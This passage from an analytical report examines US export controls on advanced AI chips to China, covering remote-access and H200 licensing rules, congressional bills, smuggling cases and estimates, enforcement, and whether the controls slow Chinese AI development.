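The regime is thus more lenient on renting than on buying. A Beijing company that wants 1,000 B200s in Germany can expect a refusal if its subsidiary tries to buy them, but a German operator that wants to rent them to the company gets a case-by-case review. This makes some sense, because the operator can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, while a government can do little about chips the customer already owns. But it also means that Chinese companies may still get access to Nvidia's best chips by renting them. How much access they get will depend on how BIS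 decides the first applications.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its writing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS gave no reason for this arrangement. In Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing a loophole that he said China had exploited for years.

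### Selling the H200 to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the rules for some sales to China while it was tightening them for Chinese companies abroad. Under a policy adopted on January 15, 2026, the H200 and weaker chips qualify for case-by-case review only if the exporter meets a list of conditions. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year.

Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The policy caps shipments to China and Macau at 50 percent of US shipments. It also requires the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any American order for advanced chips, including future orders, or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. A seller can use its order book to show that American customers are not waiting. The claim about factory capacity is harder to prove, because TSMC makes H200s and newer chips for the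 same customer, and a wafer used for one could in principle have been used for the other.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. It may choose a representative sample from a batch instead of testing every chip. The test guards against sellers shipping faster chips than they declared, but it cannot show what the buyer will do with them.

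BIS relies on the Chinese buyer, which must check its customers and prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The application must describe these checks and the physical security of the site. It must also list any remote users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company is. The exporter must certify that the sale does not breach the separate rules on military users. Relying on the buyer is probably the weakest part of the policy, because American officials have little ability to inspect a data center in China, and Chinese authorities could require a company there to serve a customer that BIS would reject.

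The policy covers only exports from the United States. A shipment straight from the factory in Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial, so chips for China have to go through the United States, where they are tested. This route allows the US government to collect money from the trade. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the arrangement put a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips when they enter the United States on their way to China, or $7,500 on a chip with a declared value of $30,000. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips as imports.

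### What Washington approved and Beijing let in

Export license applications are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Some applications for the other 2.5 million may have been pending or withdrawn rather than refused.

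Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba among the approvals. If Alibaba's chips are all H200s, they have roughly a hundred times the computing power that section 744.24 lets a foreign data center rent to Chinese companies without a license. The two policies are formally compatible, since both leave the decision to BIS, but the government was licensing very large quantities for use inside China while drafting a rule about much smaller quantities outside it.

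The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so some came before BIS had changed its review policy. President Trump had already announced that he would allow H200 sales, and his announcement seems to have mattered more than the published standard. Three people with knowledge of the matter also said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pushed staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

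Mast's committee drew attention to four approved buyers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Inquisitr noted that some approved companies were added to that list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The Pentagon's list is separate from BIS's Entity List and does not by itself block exports to the companies on it. Still, it is awkward for the Commerce Department to license large sales to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

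A license permits a sale but does not require it. The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", and the 50 percent cap applies to shipments, so BIS could approve more chips than exporters are allowed to ship. If all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, Nvidia could not deliver the last of them until American customers had received about 1.76 million.

Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in July that more Chinese companies had US licenses but that deliveries were still negligible. By then the main obstacle had become the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and had set up its own approval process. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licenses that Beijing grants case by case. Most of the chips each company was allowed under its US license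 had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

That condition left the companies with few places to put the chips. Beijing did not want most of them on the mainland, and Washington would presumably refuse to let Chinese companies take them to Malaysia or Germany. Hong Kong is one of the few places that suit both governments, because Beijing treats it as outside the mainland for customs purposes and US export law treats it as part of China. In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

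On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, AsiaOne reported.

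The $2.4 billion sales figure is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips in storage. If Nvidia had sold all of them in that quarter, the average price would have been $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price of an H200. Either most of the stored chips did not yet count as sales to China, or the figure of 600,000 is too high. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of what BIS had approved. So Beijing's import limits seem to have held back legal H200 sales in 2026 more than American licensing did.

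### Congress

Mast's release of the records was part of a longer dispute over who should decide on such sales. He also sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would treat exports of advanced AI chips to China somewhat like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before issuing a license, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a resolution blocking the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. Since a president can veto such a resolution, the bill would probably stop few sales on its own, and its larger effect would be to make each sale public before it happened.

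The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in the same month, 369 to 22. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. This goes further than section 744.24, which has to attach its conditions to the delivery of a chip or a change in its use. BIS could then, in principle, regulate a Chinese company's rental of chips in Virginia. It would also be less vulnerable to a lawsuit arguing that the 2009 opinion was right about the limits of export law.

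The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the same restrictions on chipmaking equipment as the United States, and would extend American jurisdiction over their companies' products if they did not. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, deals with verifying where chips are.

Supporters of such measures often try to attach them to the defense authorization act, which Congress passes every year. They failed in December 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. A month later, BIS included a similar idea in its H200 policy through the supply certification. Lawmakers who broadly agree with BIS's current rules still want a statute, partly because an agency can withdraw a policy much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

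### Controls on models

The government has also used export controls on AI models themselves. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare. Anthropic restored them on July 1. An executive order that month had called for developers to give the government early access to new models voluntarily and had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the article argues that a licensing system now exists in practice. The action also seems to go beyond BIS's old position on software, since most of Anthropic's customers use its models over a network and never receive a copy. Five months later, BIS removed classification 4E091, which the AI Diffusion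 Rule had created for the weights of advanced models, so the regulations no longer include a classification written for models.

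## How many controlled chips reach restricted buyers

Chinese companies also obtain advanced American chips without a license. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, naming three routes: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access. People often call all of this "smuggling". Not all of it is diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a buyer, place or use that its license or the law does not allow.

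### Shipping, buying and renting

The simplest route is to send chips to China without a license. In a Florida case described by Fortune (2026), prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake real estate company in Tampa and used it to ship Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Prosecutors said the scheme sent 400 A100s between October 2024 and January 2025, which together had only about as much computing power as 126 H100s. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 separate H200s.

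Chinese companies can also buy through a company abroad. Under the ownership test, an unlicensed sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, is diversion even if the chips stay there. If the buyer is independent, the sale may look lawful, and the diversion happens when the buyer passes the chips on.

The Super Micro case involves an intermediary of this kind. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the company then sent many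 of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The defendants are presumed innocent. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant. The indictment describes its compliance team as a target of the deception.

Renting lets buyers use chips without moving them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models home. BIS did not restrict such renting until November 2026, so this was not diversion.

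Megaspeed, a Singapore company, raises questions about all three routes. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports collected in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). It rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was legal as long as Megaspeed was not itself Chinese. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, and Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money against its Malaysian business. These links don't establish that Megaspeed has a Chinese parent company, but if its real parent were in China, its purchases since November 2023 would have needed licenses.

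US officials also suspect that Megaspeed sent some of its chips to China. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it had found there. Nvidia also said it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed denies smuggling chips.

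### Estimates built from known cases

In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS counted only what it could document and says these figures almost certainly understate the trade. The Super Micro allegations alone involve nearly two hundred times the value of the 50 shipments.

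In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would enter China that year (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a far higher estimate for 2024, between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate came from a computer model that extrapolated from press reports, with separate calculations for small shipments by shell companies and large ones by cloud companies acting as fronts. As a rough check, the researchers found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they warned that the listings were probably unreliable.

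In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of chips diverted. The first started from cases in indictments and investigative reporting, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it on the assumption that about a quarter of the trade had come to light, which gave a median of 530,000. The second started from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each handled and added an allowance for buyers who do not use these sellers, which gave 700,000.

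Epoch's combined median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. Epoch put a 90 percent probability on a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The table compares Epoch's annual figures with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk who extended the CNAS model to 2025.

| Year and source | Chips smuggled (median) | 90 percent range | H100-equivalents (median) |
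|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS model, Epoch borrowed part of it, and all three relied on much of the same journalism. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch's list. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

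The detection rate, the share of the trade that investigators and journalists have found, is even more uncertain. Epoch chose 25 percent partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The total number of chips would be ten times the known number if the rate were 10 percent, but only 1.25 times if it were 80 percent.

### What trade statistics can show

Trade statistics can help detect smuggling without relying on known cases. Both the exporting and the importing country record a shipment, and a gap between their figures can indicate indirect trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

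The largest estimate comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China. They point out that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

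Shipping an ordinary server by an indirect route is legal, and trade statistics do not separate ordinary servers from AI servers. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia uses customs code 8471.50 for computer systems and 8473.30 for accelerators and graphics cards, and that these codes alone are not enough to distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this and examine prices. The average value per unit in the trade through Malaysia and Indonesia is $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. This average, which jumped in 2026, is consistent with the price of a server with eight advanced chips, since Megaspeed's most recent known imports cost about $45,000 per chip, or $360,000 for eight. They estimate that the suspicious trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026.

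High prices are good evidence that the shipments contained AI servers, but not that they were illegal, because licensed H200s would look the same in the statistics. Too few licensed H200s have been imported to explain much of the trade, though. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China under the licenses granted since December 2025, and at $30,000 each they would be worth $1.2 billion. Trade data can also miss diversion, since smugglers sometimes declare chips as other goods. Chips rented abroad never appear in China's import figures.

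### From gigawatts to chips

The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can run depends on how much power each one needs. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts the number at up to 1.5 million, which implies one kilowatt per chip. A B200 draws about that much by itself, but a data center must also power the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. The H100 figure below comes from Sastry and colleagues' estimate for Amazon's cluster. The figure of two kilowatts for a B200 and its surrounding equipment is a rough assumption.

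| Assumption | Power per chip | Chips in 1.5 GW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, chip alone | 1 kW | 1.5 million | 3.4 million |
| H100 with server and network, without cooling | 1.25 kW | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| B200 with server, network and cooling | 2 kW | 750,000 | 1.7 million |

If the 1.5 gigawatts includes this other equipment, it amounts to roughly 750,000 to 1.2 million chips. In H100-equivalents, that is about two to two and a half times Epoch's median, but Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025. If smuggling had continued at Epoch's 2025 rate, the total by early December 2026 would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, close to the low end of the SemiAnalysis figure.

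The published trade data supports only part of that figure. At $45,000 per chip, $11 billion would buy about 245,000 chips, which would need about half a gigawatt at two kilowatts each. The rest depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private supply chain data.

Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. An Israeli security firm had just identified 32 restricted chips in China Telecom's network, though it could not tell where they physically were. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that Nvidia's chief executive had once said he was certain nobody was diverting its chips to China.

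Huang was more guarded in a written statement to two House committees on December 1. "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge," he wrote (Curi 2026, *Willful blindness*). He also said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them or would divert them. Neither claim rules out diversion without Nvidia's knowledge. A senior House Republican said after twelve hours of questioning that Huang had "recanted" his position that there was little or no smuggling.

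By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3 percent of the world's. Smuggling may still be fairly described as "a drop in the bucket" as a share of Nvidia's business. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Enforcement

BIS had a budget of $191 million in mid-2025, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the next fiscal year. CNAS estimated that BIS spent about $55 million a year on enforcing export controls of all kinds. It also estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported deals.

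One of the bureau's main tools is the end-use check, in which officers visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. A check shows only what is there on the day of the visit. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that after the real servers had gone to China, the defendants had thousands of non-working replicas set up for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection.

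A buyer's electricity supply is harder to fake. The company that received the Super Micro servers was reportedly based in Bangkok, and Grunewald points out that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need over 100 megawatts. Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred megawatts in total. A seller could have compared these figures before shipping.

The Megaspeed inquiry shows how slowly a case can move. Commerce opened it in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In June 2025, BIS agents inspected the company in Singapore with local officials, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice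 Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of December 1, 2026.

Megaspeed kept receiving chips after the inspection. Malaysian trade records show that it imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Nvidia says its ban on Megaspeed has been in place since June 2025 and that Commerce has since let it send the company parts and replacements. Yet in November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and been told no. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given US officials a figure for Megaspeed's purchases through hardware partners that was 50,000 chips too low, and inspectors who start from an incomplete list will not know that chips are missing.

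House Democrats are asking whether Nvidia influenced the US investigation of Megaspeed. In August 2025, Nvidia contacted Commerce investigators and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had said it could, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and seek guidance, and BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

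Congress has considered ways to uncover more cases. A week after the Super Micro indictment, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require chipmakers to do more to prevent smuggling (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations. The bill still needs to pass the House.

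Under a bill described in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), a whistleblower whose original information leads to a fine would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, or $20 million to $60 million from a $200 million fine. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill would also provide confidentiality and protection from retaliation, and fines would fund the program.

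The model is the whistleblower program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which CNAS credits with helping to collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. The approach seems well suited to chip smuggling, because a large scheme needs many people to order, pack and ship the chips, and any of them could report it. But the reward depends on the government collecting a fine, which is realistic when the violator is an American manufacturer or a large distributor, and much less so when it is a foreign shell company with no assets in the United States.

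## Do the controls slow frontier AI development in China?

The case for keeping advanced chips out of China depends on four claims: frontier models take a great deal of compute to develop, the controls leave Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have, the shortage delays them, and the delay is worth the controls' drawbacks. Critics dispute each of these claims.

### Compute and capability

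For years, developers have acted as if better models need more compute, roughly quadrupling the amount used to train notable models each year. Among the models that Our World in Data charts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest compute estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, and the seven models with the highest estimates all come from American companies. But about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

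On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic now recommends a legal threshold of 10^25 operations. Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, said a threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

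*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training and called it bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters. A reply pointed out that, given the word "most", Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

Algorithmic progress means any improvement in method that gives the same capability for less compute. To measure it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into a single scale, which lets researchers compare models that have no tests in common. Epoch AI compared scores on that scale with training compute and found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start of 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later.

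Some of the gains come from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practices tasks and software rewards good results. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports from Kaplan's data that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

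Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a lab with nine times the research compute of an equally staffed rival would progress 9^0.45, or about 2.7, times as fast. As AI systems take over more of the research, compute also supplies more of the labor, and the speed advantage moves closer to ninefold. Many improvements also yield substantial gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a design that is 1.1 times as efficient in a small run might be four times as efficient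 in a very large one.

Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At 40 percent of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours on an H100. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic spent that quarter. The rest presumably goes mostly to experiments, other training runs and serving customers.

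A company needs enormous compute to stay at the frontier year after year, but far less to train one very good model. Thirty thousand H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 100 days, and Epoch's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. Export controls are therefore very unlikely to stop a large Chinese developer from completing a run of that size, but they can limit how many experiments it runs beforehand and how many customers it serves afterwards.

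### How much compute China has

The United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent of what was added in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, so the average AI chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

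Other estimates are similar. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts US compute at seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a ratio of nine to one. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China has three of the 60 largest AI data centers in Epoch's records.

These figures may understate China's position. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. These records omit chips that Huawei makes and packages in China, and they can assign smuggled chips to the wrong country, so the result depends on how well Epoch estimated both separately. The figures also count chips by country, so China's total excludes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may even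 build a data center in the United States and use it from China.

It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused. The best evidence of unmet demand is the 3.4 million chips that companies applied to sell to China. If most were H200s, their combined computing power would exceed all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. Suppliers may have applied to sell more than they expected to, but Chinese companies clearly wanted far more American chips than they could get.

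Lower spending also explains part of the gap. In February 2025, Alibaba pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It later said it would spend more, but the original pledge works out to less than half of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. Beijing has also contributed to the gap by limiting imports of the H200. Without the controls, China would have more compute, but probably still much less than the United States.

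### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chip manufacturer, makes most of them. Huawei does not publish production figures. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, reportedly aimed for about 500,000 chips of all kinds.

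An Ascend 910C has about four fifths of the TPP of an H100. If Huawei met its target, its 910Cs would add the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, which is less than the computing power of the 600,000 H200s reported to be in storage in Hong Kong. The world total is around 44 million H100-equivalents by Liang's figures, so a year of 910C production would add about 1 percent.

SMIC's main handicap is its equipment. It cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses an older generation and exposes the same layer of a chip several times. This takes longer and ruins more chips. Some of Huawei's earlier chips avoided the problem because they contained processors made by TSMC. Huawei had obtained these processors through an intermediary, and the supply was limited.

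Memory may be the tighter constraint. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies can no longer freely import. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 chips, well short of Huawei's target. But Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory and was developing its own, so the target may still have been within reach.

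### The gap in months

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by counting the months from when an American model first reaches a given capability score to when a Chinese model matches it. Using this method with its capabilities index, Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, without giving a method. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months and links it to a crackdown on distillation as well as to the chip controls.

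Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer copy some of the results of expensive research. It can therefore make a lab with little compute look closer to the frontier than its own research would bring it. Tuning a model for well-known tests has the same effect. Because labs keep some models private for months, release dates may not show which lab had a capability first.

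Chinese developers say that the compute shortage holds them back. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. In January 2026, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while American labs could devote large amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at under 20 percent. Developers have a motive to blame a shortage for a weaker product, but these statements are consistent with the compute figures.

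A simple calculation shows how long a compute shortage of a given size should delay a follower. Suppose the follower learns about new methods as soon as the leader does and has a fixed amount of compute for training. It can match the leader's model once better algorithms have made up the difference in compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and the United States as a whole has about nine times as much as China.

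Whether the controls slow frontier AI development in China depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered only the most efficient model so far at each level of capability, and found that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few unusually wasteful models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Later developers could easily improve on those models, so the high figure may be a poor measure of progress among the best labs.

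| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay with 3.5 times less compute | Delay with 9 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times (Epoch AI) | 8 months | 15 months |
| 16 times (MIRI, low) | 5 months | 10 months |
| 60 times (MIRI, high) | 4 months | 6 months |

If the follower's compute also grew fourfold a year, the delays in the top row would shrink to about five and eight months. The observed gap of six to nine months is within the range of these results, so a shortage of compute could explain all of it. But slow diffusion of new methods or a difference in talent or data could produce the same gap.

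### The missing comparison

No study can observe a China without export controls, and the controls apply to all Chinese companies, which leaves no comparison group within the country. OpenAI also released ChatGPT eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and American spending on AI soared. That boom could have caused any widening of the gap between American and Chinese AI after 2022. Even if the gap narrowed, it could have narrowed faster without the controls.

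It is also unclear when any slowdown would have begun, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy the A800 and H800 until late 2023, and chips last for years. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3's success mainly shows that the 2022 thresholds still allowed exports of good chips, though it is sometimes cited as proof that the controls failed.

The French developer Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, but like Chinese developers, it has remained behind the American leaders. Capital and talent must therefore account for some of the gap between followers and the frontier. The comparison is rough, because Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer than Mistral and would probably buy far more chips if they could.

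In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training, which delayed the release. This is closer to an experiment, because the company and the project stayed the same while the chips changed. It is a single case, and Huawei's software may have improved since, but it suggests that Chinese chips were a worse substitute for Nvidia's in training than their TPP implied.

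*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how slower growth in compute would affect the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In its model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown holds back AI agents both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. The paper does not model China, and a country that can copy methods discovered elsewhere would lose less than the model implies.

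The November 2026 rule may provide the best test yet. Sellers of Nvidia chips reacted by refusing to supply data center companies that rent any capacity to Chinese customers, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Nvidia itself had allowed these companies to rent up to half of their chips to Chinese customers. If Chinese developers lose much of their rented compute within a few months, their models should fall further behind during 2027. But American labs are also trying to stop distillation, which will make the two effects hard to separate.

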